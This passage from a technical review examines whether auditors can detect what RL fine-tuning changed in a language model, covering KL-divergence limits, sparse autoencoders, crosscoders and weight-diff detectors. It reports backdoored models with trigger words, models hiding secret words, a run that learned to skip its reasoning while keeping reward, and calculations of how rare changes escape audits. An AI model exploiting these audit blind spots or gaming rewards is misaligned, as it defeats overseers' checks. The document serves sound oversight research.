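B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D̄ is the average KL divergence per token, measured on old-task text written by the earlier model. The guarantee is sound but hard to use, because for 2,000-token answers scored 0 or 1, the divergence must be below 0.00001 nats per token to guarantee that accuracy falls by no more than 10 points.

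In a simulation with simple bell curves, Chen and colleagues found that RL began to cause forgetting as they moved the new task further from anything the starting model did. The base model can already solve the language-model tasks in these studies some of the time, since otherwise RL would have no rewarded answers to learn from. RL for entirely new abilities may therefore move a model further than these results suggest.

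*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports an RL model that retained more of its earlier abilities than an SFT model, despite having the larger KL divergence from the base. This is a weak counterexample to the law. The study used one model with 3 billion weights, measured divergence on old tasks instead of the new one, and started RL from the SFT model, so RL may have restored abilities that SFT had damaged.

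Joshi and colleagues argue that SFT forgets so much in these studies partly because researchers choose the training settings that give the highest score on the new task. In a tool-use task, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered SFT's accuracy on the new task by about 1 point but kept its score on earlier abilities 9 points higher. When they repeated one of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, training Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions, they found SFT settings that matched GRPO's accuracy with essentially no forgetting.

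They also compared SFT with self-distillation, an on-policy method in which a copy of the model that has seen the example answer guides the model's own attempts. When they chose settings for both learning and retention, SFT was competitive in chemistry and tool use. On legal questions, SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. On-policy training worked across a wider range of settings, but aggressive settings could still cause severe forgetting.

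These results are evidence against the claim that retention requires on-policy data, but not against the link with KL divergence. Joshi and colleagues did not report KL divergence, and a gentler SFT run may also stay closer to its base model. Shenfeld and colleagues also varied the learning rate and batch size, and it is unclear why they found no comparable SFT runs. Their lowest SFT learning rate for language models was 0.00001.

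How close behaviour stays to the base model also depends on the training examples. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that SFT on answers from a large Qwen3 model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen3 model, whose own answers were presumably more like the teacher's. The Qwen3 SFT model even beat the RL models on a set of hard science questions outside its training. An auditor therefore cannot infer from the label "RL" or "SFT" how close a model has stayed to its base.

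### Where the two models' words differ

An average divergence leaves open whether RL nudges every word or changes a few words a lot. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared the two models' predictions at each token of text that the RL model had written. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

$$D_{\text{JS}}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

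Jensen-Shannon divergence, unlike KL divergence, is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), which limits how much a few extreme tokens can raise the average.

In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DAPO, more than 83% of token positions had near-zero divergence from the base model, although DAPO has no KL penalty. In SimpleRL, a GRPO model trained with tighter constraints, more than 98% did. SFT changed the predictions at many more positions. The changes from RL were largest on average at the start of an answer, with a smaller rise at the end. Where the predictions stayed the same, the base model mostly already gave one token a high probability.

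This is a third kind of sparsity, separate from the share of unchanged weights and the share of weights that are zero. It can exist even if RL changed every weight.

Changing a few token predictions can produce most of the benefit of RL training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they trained with GRPO side by side on 120 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The base model wrote each answer, but wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed, the program inserted the RL model's choice.

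| Method | Accuracy | Share of RL gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | – |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Same start, base model's top choice wherever the models differ | 14.7% | 51% |
| RL model's top choice wherever the models differ | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| RL model | 19.3% | 100% |

The top choices differed at about 4% of positions. The 95% confidence interval for the recovered share is 77.0% to 108.6%. On MATH-500, an easier benchmark, the same procedure recovered between 86.5% and 106.6% of the gain for three pairs of models, including a Llama pair.

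The experiment also suggests that on harder problems, RL improves more than the opening of an answer. Wang and colleagues matched RL on easier mathematics by fixing the first tokens, but here the opening gave only about a third of the gain. Later choices added more. In a sample of successful answers, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Simple rules could not imitate the later choices. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, as the RL model often does, cut accuracy to 4.5%.

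The hybrid's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the length of the base model's. Four percent of that is roughly 250 tokens from the RL model in each answer. The base model continues from text that includes these tokens, so one early change can redirect everything after it. Whole answers can therefore differ greatly even when most next-token predictions agree. Among 16 answers to the same problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 distinct openings, compared with 3.2 for the RL model.

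Auditors can read the tokens at which the models disagree, which makes this kind of comparison easier to interpret than a list of changed weights. But Zhang and colleagues found those tokens by running both models on known mathematics problems, and the method can't show how the models differ on prompts that nobody has tried.

### Close, therefore harmless?

Suppose an auditor measures a very small KL divergence between an RL model and its base. Two calculations show how much harm is still possible.

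In the first, RL leaves the model exactly as it was on all prompts except one in a million, where it now always gives an answer that the base model would almost never give. If the base model gave that answer with a probability of about two in a billion, the divergence on that prompt is 20 nats with the trained model first. Averaged over all prompts, it is

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 20 = 0.00002 \text{ nats}$$

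The smallest divergence that Chen and colleagues measured for GRPO in their two small models was 0.4 nats, 20,000 times as much, and they estimated it from 100 examples. A random sample of 100 prompts would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the altered prompt. An auditor would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of including it.

In the second calculation, the change affects every prompt. The trained model behaves like its base 99% of the time and gives a wholly new answer 1% of the time. With the base model first, the divergence is

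$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = -\ln 0.99 \approx 0.01 \text{ nats}$$

whatever the new answer is. With the trained model first, it depends on b, the probability that the base model gave to the new answer:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \approx 0.99 \ln 0.99 + 0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{b}$$

This is about 0.15 nats if b is one in a billion. It grows without limit as b shrinks and is infinite if b is zero.

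The order matters because the two divergences are sensitive to different changes. With the base model first, the average is over the base model's answers, so it rises when the trained model loses old behaviour, which makes it suitable for studying forgetting. An auditor worried about new behaviour needs the trained model first, because samples from the base model would almost never contain it. Even then, 100 samples from the trained model would miss a behaviour that occurs in 1% of conversations about 37% of the time, although the behaviour would appear about 10,000 times in a million conversations.

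A small average does guarantee something. Divergence is never negative, so an average of 0.01 nats means that at most one prompt in 2,000 can have changed by 20 nats or more. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, also limits how much more common any behaviour can have become:

$$|\text{change in frequency}| \le \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$$

If the divergence from the base model is 0.01 nats, the probability of any behaviour, averaged over the prompts, can differ by at most about 7 percentage points. Using this limit to guarantee that no behaviour has become more common by one in a million would require a divergence below 2 × 10⁻¹² nats, which is far too small to estimate by sampling.

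Both guarantees apply only to prompts drawn from the same source as those used in the measurement. If the measurement used mathematics problems, RL could still have greatly changed what the model does when a user asks for medical advice or gives it control of a computer.

Averaging over prompts hides a rare change in behaviour. An auditor who compared the two models on the affected prompt could not miss the change, because they differ there by 20 nats, but finding that prompt is difficult.

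## Whether a located change can be explained

An auditor who has the model files from before and after RL can find every changed weight by subtracting one set of weights from the other. The sixth step of the hopeful argument is that the auditor can then explain what the model learned. This requires connecting the changed weights to something a person can name, such as a tendency to refuse medical questions.

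### One changed weight, four changed features

A small network shows why explaining a located change is hard. Its first layer turns an input x into four hidden numbers h, and its second layer turns h into four scores that an auditor can name: formality, refusal, French and code.

$$h = w\,x, \qquad y = W_2 h, \qquad W_2 = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&1\\ 1&1&-1&-1\\ 1&-1&1&-1\\ 1&-1&-1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

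Suppose that training changes only the four first-layer weights w, and that x is 1.

| Change to w | Weights changed | Change in the four scores |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 4 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |

The two updates have the same norm, but the sparse one shifts all four scores while the dense one shifts only formality. An update that changes few weights can therefore still change many of the properties an auditor wants to name.

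The effect also depends on weights that never changed. If the second layer copied each hidden number to one score, the sparse update would affect formality alone. Training left the second layer unchanged, so it doesn't appear in the diff, but it determines how the changed weight affects the scores. A real model has dozens of later layers, and their nonlinear steps can make a change matter for some inputs and not others.

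Interpretability researchers call a pattern in a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) a "feature" if it corresponds to something recognisable. In the toy network, the rows of W₂ show what the features are. In a language model, researchers have to find them. The main obstacle, as *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) explains, is superposition, which means that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features must overlap.

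### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the overlapping features. Its input is the activation vector a that a model produces at one layer for one token, collected over a large body of text. It learns an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder computes a strength for each of many thousands of features, and TopK sets all but the k largest strengths to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the remaining features' directions, which are columns of W_dec. Training adjusts both parts until the rebuilt vector â is close to a.

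The analyst gets a list of unlabelled features. To name one, the analyst (or another language model) looks at the text where the feature is strongest and guesses what the examples have in common. The analyst can test the guess by steering, which adds the feature's direction to the activations as the model runs, or by ablation, which removes it. If steering a supposed refusal feature makes the model refuse, the name has some support.

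### Following the same features through RL

Two autoencoders trained separately number their features differently, so feature 500 in one doesn't correspond to feature 500 in the other. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoided this problem by training a single autoencoder on activations from the base model and all its RL checkpoints. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO, saved 13 checkpoints over 600 steps, and followed 12,288 features in the 27th of the model's 28 layers.

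Only about ten features changed substantially. RL strengthened features for arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, and breaks between paragraphs or reasoning steps. It weakened features for the people, objects and units in a problem. The changes were largest in the late layers, but this doesn't show that RL mainly changed late weights, because changes can accumulate from layer to layer.

Du and colleagues then added the strengthened directions to the base model. They scored each answer in three ways because the reward required a correct answer inside a particular wrapper, such as an answer tag.

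| Model | Correct and wrapped | Correct in any format | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base, steered | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

According to the abstract, steering recovers around 80% of RL's performance gain. In this table, however, steering gains slightly more than RL (14.2 points against 12.5), and the paper doesn't show where the 80% comes from. The margins of error are consistent with a test of about 120 problems. If the test was that size, the scores of the steered model and the RL model differ by two problems.

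Most of this gain came from formatting. The base model already reached the right answer 27.5% of the time but earned credit for only 5%, and RL mainly taught it to put its answers in the required format. The features explain that change well. Steering along random directions did not produce the same peak, and doubling the steering strength cut accuracy to zero.

The features explain much less of the improvement in reasoning. When Du and colleagues trained for 2,000 more steps, accuracy in any format rose to 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the base model. They also found a small set of features that seem to support arithmetic. Ablating these features lowered the RL model's accuracy on GSM8K by 12 points in one test and by 30 or more in others, while ablating a set of formatting features had almost no effect. But activating the arithmetic features in the base model raised accuracy by only 6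 points, compared with about 34 from RL, which leaves more than four fifths of the gain unexplained. These features stayed active throughout an answer in the RL model but faded in the base model, so activating them by a fixed amount may poorly reproduce what RL changed.

Steering's ability to reproduce the gain from RL is less impressive when simple prompting can reproduce nearly all of it. On GSM8K, a few worked examples in the prompt raised the base model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly the 76.0% it reached after RL. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL raised it to 61.4%.

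The autoencoder also leaves about 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and this method can't detect changes in that part of the activations. In one run, the model learned the unwanted behaviour of skipping the reasoning on its training problems and writing only the answer. The average length fell from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high. The researchers recognised this from the length of the answers and don't name any feature that revealed it.

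### Crosscoders

A crosscoder extends the autoencoder to two models. It takes the activations of both models on the same text and learns one shared list of features:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}^{O}a^{O} + W_{\text{enc}}^{T}a^{T} + b\bigr), \qquad \hat a^{O} = W_{\text{dec}}^{O}f + b^{O}, \qquad \hat a^{T} = W_{\text{dec}}^{T}f + b^{T}$$

O stands for the original model and T for the tuned one, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature has one strength but two directions, d^O and d^T, one for rebuilding each model's activations. The analyst compares their lengths:

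$$\text{share} = \frac{\lVert d^{T} \rVert}{\lVert d^{O} \rVert + \lVert d^{T} \rVert}$$

A share of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a share near 1 means almost only the tuned model uses it. The analyst can therefore start with the features that training seems to have added.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used crosscoders to compare SFT with RL. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on 47,000 mathematics problems, either with GRPO or with SFT on a larger model's correct solutions. They compared each trained model with its base, then built a single crosscoder covering the base, SFT and RL models. SFT produced many features that belonged almost entirely to the SFT model, while RL produced few such features of its own and mostly adjusted the strength of features that all three models shared.

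SFT added more features than RL, which fits the smaller changes in weights and behaviour after RL. But the learning rate for SFT was 50 times that for RL, so SFT may have added more features only because it changed the weights more. Many of the weight studies have the same weakness.

Shi and colleagues also report that the features most specific to RL kept changing during training, while those specific to SFT settled early. They trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, although they warn elsewhere that features from separate crosscoders are not directly comparable. The SFT features did match across checkpoints, so the feature numbering was not random. But if few features stand out after RL, small errors could change which ones rank highest at each checkpoint.

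To explain why RL on mathematics also helped on other subjects, the team collected questions that the RL model answered correctly and the base model did not. They looked for features that were more active in the RL model on these questions in all five test sets, and found 50 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger. Setting these features to zero made the RL models fail 14% to 46% of these questions. Setting them to a high value made the base models answer 12.5% to 56% correctly.

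These percentages describe only the selected questions, and guessing could account for some of them. On OpenBookQA, a test set with four options per question, the smaller base model scored 23.6% and the RL model 27.2%. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so many of the selected questions may be ones the RL model guessed correctly. Amplifying the features made the base model answer 36% of the selected questions correctly, but an intervention that only scrambled its choices would get about 25%. The paper reports no test with randomly chosen features. Even if the features do what Shi and colleagues propose, the RL models still answered 54% to 86% of the questions correctly without them.

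### A feature for tool use

Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, studied a more specific skill, calling software tools. They compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version that other researchers had trained with RL to do this. Most of their 48 crosscoders reserved some features for each model by forcing the other model's direction to zero. Steering one of the features reserved for the RL model increased that model's rate of correct tool calls by 65 percentage points. The test had only 40 prompts, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 48 to 82 points.

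The score counts a call as correct if it names any tool listed in the prompt, even one that doesn't suit the request. In the paper's example, the unsteered model asks what the user wants. The steered model writes its own user request, about splitting a list of numbers, and then calls a tool to fulfil it. The feature therefore seems to control whether the model calls a tool, which is narrower than the ability to use one. Shportko and colleagues likewise describe their results as changes in the model's propensity to make tool calls.

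The RL model made correct calls on only 19% of prompts, even though its developers had trained it to make them. Replacing its activations with the crosscoder's imperfect copies was alone enough to raise the average to 50%. The same replacement in the base model raised its score from 0% to 6.8%, and the base model never produced the required format. The team steered only the RL model, so it is unknown whether the feature would give the base model the skill. They also did not remove the feature from the RL model, so it is unknown how much of RL's own gain depends on it.

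The reserved features captured only part of the change. Steering 38 of the shared features worked almost as well, with a gain of 62.5 points. Shportko and colleagues conclude that the reserved section concentrates what is specific to RL but does not isolate it. An auditor who examined only the features unique to the RL model would miss part of what RL had changed.

### From changed weights to changed features

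All of these studies start from activations, which depend on every weight in the earlier layers, changed or not. They can show that a feature became stronger without showing which weight changes were responsible. Two methods come closer to connecting weights with features.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, model the effect of the changed weights in MLP layers directly. They keep the base model's MLP and train a small sparse network T, the adapter, to supply the difference:

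$$\text{MLP}_{\text{tuned}}(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x)$$

Every feature of T therefore describes a change that fine-tuning made in that layer. The team compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that had learned to reason by training on answers from DeepSeek-R1. When the adapters replaced the changed MLP weights, the model recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy gain on most tests.

A language model classified a sample of the features. About 48% looked like features found in any language model, 37% concerned technical subjects such as mathematics and code, and only 8.6% related directly to reasoning. The team traced hesitation words such as "wait" to 2.4% of the features. Removing those features shortened the answers by more than half without lowering accuracy on three of four tests. The most conspicuous new behaviour therefore contributed little to the gain, which is a useful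 warning for auditors.

The adapters still don't explain individual weights, since T is trained to reproduce the combined effect of all the changes in a layer. They also leave the changes to the attention layers in place and unexplained. The tuned model was trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers through SFT, so the method's success may not carry over to an RL update.

*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) makes the link simpler by restricting the update in advance. In a rank-one LoRA, the update to each matrix is a column b times a row a:

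$$\Delta W x = b\,(a^{\top}x)$$

When the update to a weight matrix has rank one, it can be written as baᵀ, and its effect on each token depends on the single number aᵀx, where x is the matrix's input. An analyst can look for the text where this number is large, as with an autoencoder feature. In a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, such an update recovered 73% to 90% of the reasoning performance of full fine-tuning, and its directions were about as interpretable as MLP neurons. The changed weights and the features are nearly the same thing here, but only because the developer chose to restrict training to this kind of update.

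Neither method traces the scattered weight changes from a full RL run to the features they affect. There is still no method that does this for ordinary RL.

### Finding narrow changes

Auditors often worry about a narrow change, such as one false belief or one hidden habit. Standard crosscoders are poorly suited to finding these. They earn most of their score by rebuilding what the two models share, and a rare, weak difference adds so little error that ignoring it costs almost nothing. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add a second goal, which is to predict the difference between the two models' activations:

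$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta} = \bigl\lVert (a^{T} - a^{O}) - (W_{\text{dec}}^{T} - W_{\text{dec}}^{O})\,z_{\Delta} \bigr\rVert^2$$

Only a separate group of features, with strengths z_Δ, can contribute to this prediction, so the shared features cannot account for the difference. The training text includes answers written by each model, which makes the differences easier to see.

The team tested the method on ten models deliberately given narrow behaviours. Some stated a false claim about baking or an election, some gave dangerous advice, one concealed a secret word, and one expressed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. The method found a relevant feature in all ten. An earlier crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six, and a standard crosscoder on four or five (the paper gives both figures). In most cases, adjusting one to three features was enough to strengthen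 or weaken the behaviour.

Kassem and colleagues knew what each model had learned when they judged whether a feature was relevant. As a partial check, they gave another language model examples of each feature's effects and asked it to infer the purpose of the training. Its scores were similar to those of the best existing method on most tasks. They also compared two identical copies of a model and found no false differences, with every share between 0.492 and 0.506.

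Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, describe activation differences in words instead of listing features. A natural language autoencoder has one part that describes an activation vector in text and another that rebuilds the vector from the text alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The team gave the first part the difference between a tuned model's activations and those of the original.

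They tested 20 tuned versions of each of four models, with 7 to 70 billion weights. Each version had learned to hide a different secret word while hinting at it. The prompts never mentioned the secret word, but it appeared in the descriptions for most versions. It appeared most often at tokens that come before the user's message, so the auditor did not need to know a triggering prompt or let the model write anything. "Book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" appeared regardless of the secret word, so hits on those two words are weak evidence.

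The method did less well with behaviour that no single word can describe. For three models trained on harmful financial, medical or sports advice, an automated judge gave the method's descriptions of the training an average score of 2.67 out of 5. The best existing method scored 3.55, and an agent that could only question the two models being compared scored 1.80. The method's descriptions tended to start with the style of the text, such as a blog article, and mention the harmful subject only in passing.

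Neither study tested a model that had acquired its unwanted behaviour through RL.

### Would a second run look the same?

When researchers compare one base model with one RL model, they attribute every difference to RL. Some differences may come from chance factors, such as the order of the training examples, and would be absent if the developer repeated the run. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*.

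The study used autoencoders at two layers of Qwen3-1.7B to record which pairs of features, one from each layer, were active together. It kept the 10,000 strongest pairs from each model. The distance between two models is 1 minus the Jaccard index of their lists, so it is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. A change counts as detected if a tuned model is further from the base model than any two runs of the same training are from each other.

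| Training | Distance between runs | Distance from base | Runs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

SFT passed clearly, although chance alone could have produced more than half of its distance from the base. DPO was borderline, with three of four runs passing at both 12 and 60 steps. No GRPO run passed, even though GRPO had improved the model's accuracy at its task. Public checkpoints of Tülu 3 show a similar pattern. The SFT stage moved the model by 0.33 and the DPO stage by 0.20, while two alternative RL stages moved it by 0.04 and 0.09. The two RL models were 0.10 apart, so each was closer to its starting point than to the other.

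This does not show that RL had no consistent effect. Suppose each run adds a shared change c and its own random change n to the base, with all of these changes perpendicular to one another. The squared distances are then

$$\text{to the base: } \lVert c \rVert^2 + \lVert n \rVert^2, \qquad \text{between runs: } 2\lVert n \rVert^2$$

If c and n are the same size, the two distances are equal and the test detects nothing, even though half of each run's squared change is shared. This is only an illustration, because the team's measure is not an ordinary distance, but the team also cautions that the test cannot rule out a change common to all runs. They measured GRPO's effect on general text, and it might be clearer on the task the model learned.

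The test also needs many repeated training runs to be conclusive. Chen, Le and colleagues prove that when k repeated runs all pass, the guaranteed false-alarm rate can't be lower than 1/(k + 1), however large the difference is. Four runs therefore give 20%, and reaching 5% takes 19. The team later repeated the SFT training 20 times, and every run passed, but few auditors could ask a developer to repeat a large RL run even once.

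The feature studies of RL do not meet this standard. Du and colleagues come closest. They compared four RL algorithms and found that the overall patterns of feature change were moderately correlated, at 0.42 on average, and that the features RL weakened were more consistent than those it strengthened. Shportko and colleagues studied a single pair of models. Kassem and colleagues tested their method on identical copies of a model, which shows that it does not report differences where there are none, but not that it excludes differences between two runs of the same training.

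The tools also add noise. Chen, Le and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained on the same data share only about 30% of their features. In their own work, rebuilding the list of pairs on a different type of GPU changed the result about as much as repeating the training did, so they withdrew an earlier claim about DPO.

A difference that passes the test still needs an explanation. The team found that disrupting the features behind the pairs SFT had added changed the model's output far more than disrupting random features. But they could not show that SFT had made those features more important, so they claim only a change in structure, not in mechanism.

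### Do small changes help or hinder?

A small update helps in one respect, because tools built for the base model keep working. Du and colleagues' autoencoder fitted the last RL checkpoint almost as well as the base model, and the base-model autoencoder used by Chen, Le and colleagues reconstructed the GRPO-trained model's activations as well as the base model's. The natural language autoencoders also transferred to most lightly tuned models without retraining, but one was useless on a version of Qwen after heavy further training on code.

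An autoencoder can fit the activations well overall and still miss the change an auditor is looking for, because the update contributes so little to them. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) found that base-model autoencoders failed to reconstruct what a LoRA update adds, and warns that an audit based on them could miss it. It proposes training an autoencoder on the difference between the two models' activations instead. Subtracting the base model's activations, as Kassem and colleagues and Blasi Núñez and colleagues also do, removes what the two models share but leaves the random part of the change, which may be as large as the consistent part in a light RL run.

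Testing on narrowly trained models may also make the task look easier than it is. Chen, Le and colleagues cite work showing that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activations, even when the model reads random text, and that these traces can be used to identify the subject of the training. Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removes them. A developer's RL run on many tasks may likewise leave no such trace of any one behaviour it taught.

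## Whether weight differences can reveal unwanted behaviour

The last step of the hopeful argument is that studying what RL changed will reveal any unwanted behaviour it introduced. An auditor might manage this without knowing what each part of the update does, since a test can still flag the update as suspicious. How useful such a test is depends on what it checks for, what access it requires and how often it is wrong.

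An auditor may want to check whether an update is of a known kind, such as one that removes a model's refusals. The auditor can collect examples of that kind and measure how closely the new update resembles them. Finding out what an update did without knowing what to look for is much harder, and success at recognising known changes is little evidence that an auditor can discover unknown ones.

An audit can miss a bad model or raise a false alarm about a good one. Raising the score needed to flag a model reduces false alarms but increases misses. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds in one number, the AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. An auditor judging a single model still has to pick a threshold, and the AUROC does not give the error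 rates at that threshold.

### Small updates with large effects

An auditor can't ignore an update just because it is small, since changing a tiny share of the weights can greatly change a model's behaviour. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model, tends to repeat itself until it runs out of tokens. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) trained only 140 weights out of 873 million, using the model's own correct answers. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 15.4% to 39.0%.

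Training 1,398 weights with large gradients raised accuracy to 42.9%, compared with 16.3% for 1,398 random ones. With 139,750 weights, or 0.016% of the model, random positions worked about as well as chosen ones. An edit that changes a small share of the weights can therefore still have a large effect.

Syed also found out how much of the edit works. Nearly two thirds of the 1,398 weights lie in four columns of matrices in the first three layers. Each column multiplies one internal number, and in this model those four numbers hardly vary from token to token. If such a number has mean μ and training changes its column by Δ, the layer's output shifts by almost the same vector everywhere:

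$$b \approx \mu\,\Delta$$

Training only these four columns gave about the same accuracy as the full edit. Adding three fixed vectors to the original model, one per layer, reproduced the accuracy of the four-column version. An auditor could not have learned this from the positions of the changed weights alone, and would also have needed to run the base model and notice that the four numbers were nearly constant.

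The edit added little mathematical ability. The unedited model already scored 41.0% with its reasoning mode switched off, so the edit mainly let the model finish its answers.

Harmful changes can also be compact. A rank-one change to some of a model's matrices can be enough to remove its refusals. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 to 8 billion weights on 1,000 examples, half of which paired a trigger word with toxic answers. After 200 steps, the models gave toxic answers to at least 99.7% of prompts with the trigger and at most 0.5% of those without it. These results show that an auditor cannot dismiss an update just because it is small. None of them comes from RL, and they do not show that small RL updates are often harmful.

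### Language models that edit weights

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had repaired the same looping model by editing its weights directly, without gradient training. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) gives their figures. Astra worked in a Python session and could run the model on practice problems for up to 50 forward passes. It traced the loops to one direction in the outputs of two middle layers and changed 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the model. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the 32,768-token limit fell from 93.0% to 33.1%.

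Syed examined the published weights and found that the edit has rank one in each of the two matrices it changes. On the 64 affected columns of each,

$$W' = W - 6\,u u^{\top} W$$

where u is the direction Astra found. Subtracting uuᵀW once would remove the signal along u. Subtracting it six times leaves −5 times the original, so the edit reverses the signal and amplifies it.

The result replicates. In Syed's own test, the edited model scored 52.1%, counting only finished, correct answers. Kundu repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which raised the score from 6.7% to 58.1% but changed a different part of the model.

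| Found by | Main location of the edit | MATH-500 after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | two middle layers | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | final normalization and the scores of two output tokens | 58.1% |
| Gradient training of 1,398 weights | first three layers | 45.7% |

All three tests used the 32,768-token limit, though their scoring rules differed slightly. Edits in different places fix the same fault. Syed also found that combining Astra's edit with a half-strength gradient edit raised the score to 62.2%, more than either achieved alone. An auditor therefore cannot infer the cause of a fault from a successful repair alone, and the same change in behaviour can come from quite different weight changes.

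There are other reasons for caution. About a third of Claude's gain came from scaling the final normalization, which has the same effect as sampling the model's words more randomly. Neither Astra nor Claude could improve Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit that raises a benchmark score may come from search rather than from understanding the weights. The Oxford researcher Fazl Barez suggests in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* that the ability probably emerged only because Astra's training covered similar human experiments from earlier.

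Broader tests also give weaker results. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) set agents 42 tasks in reading, repairing and writing weights. The best agents could read small networks but could not yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a hard one. The looping fault may have been unusually easy to repair. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that a 27-billion-weight model that edited itself gained at most 6.6 points on mathematics, and that three smaller versions made no edit or broke themselves.

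### Comparing an update with known examples

Bao and colleagues developed TRACE, an audit that detects whether SFT taught a model to comply with harmful requests. The auditor needs the unknown model's weights, a trusted copy of its base model and a set of reference models trained from the same base. The auditor trains some reference models to comply with harmful requests, some to refuse them and some on harmless tasks. TRACE does not run the unknown model or use its training data.

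The auditor averages the updates of the harmful reference models to get H. Averaging the two harmless groups, with equal weight for each, gives N. The next step finds the amounts a and b of each, neither of them negative, that together best match the unknown update:

$$\Delta W \approx aH + bN, \qquad s_H = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If the best match is 0.2H + 0.6N, the score s_H is 0.25. The score depends only on the part of the update that lies along the two reference directions. If training also added a large change perpendicular to both, s_H would still be 0.25. An auditor can therefore get a reassuring score for an update that is mostly unlike anything in the reference set.

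In their main experiment, Bao and colleagues trained 760 models from four base models, varying the share of harmful examples from 0% to 100%. Within each family, ranking the models by score gave almost the same order as ranking them by share of harmful examples, with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992. The score also depended on what a model learned to do, not only on the topics it saw. When two models were trained on identical prompts, the one trained on harmful answers scored higher than the one trained on refusals.

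The table compares TRACE with simpler scores, as AUROCs averaged over the four bases.

| Score | Same data sources as the references | Same prompts, compliance or refusal | Different harmful data set | Entirely new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the update | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Statistics of its singular values | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| TRACE | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

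The size and spectrum of an update reveal little about whether its purpose was harmful. Consistent with this, Altaf found that a DPO update and a control with half its preferences swapped had nearly the same rank measures. TRACE does better because it compares the update's direction with examples. Using only four to eight reference models per group gave nearly the same results as using all sixteen.

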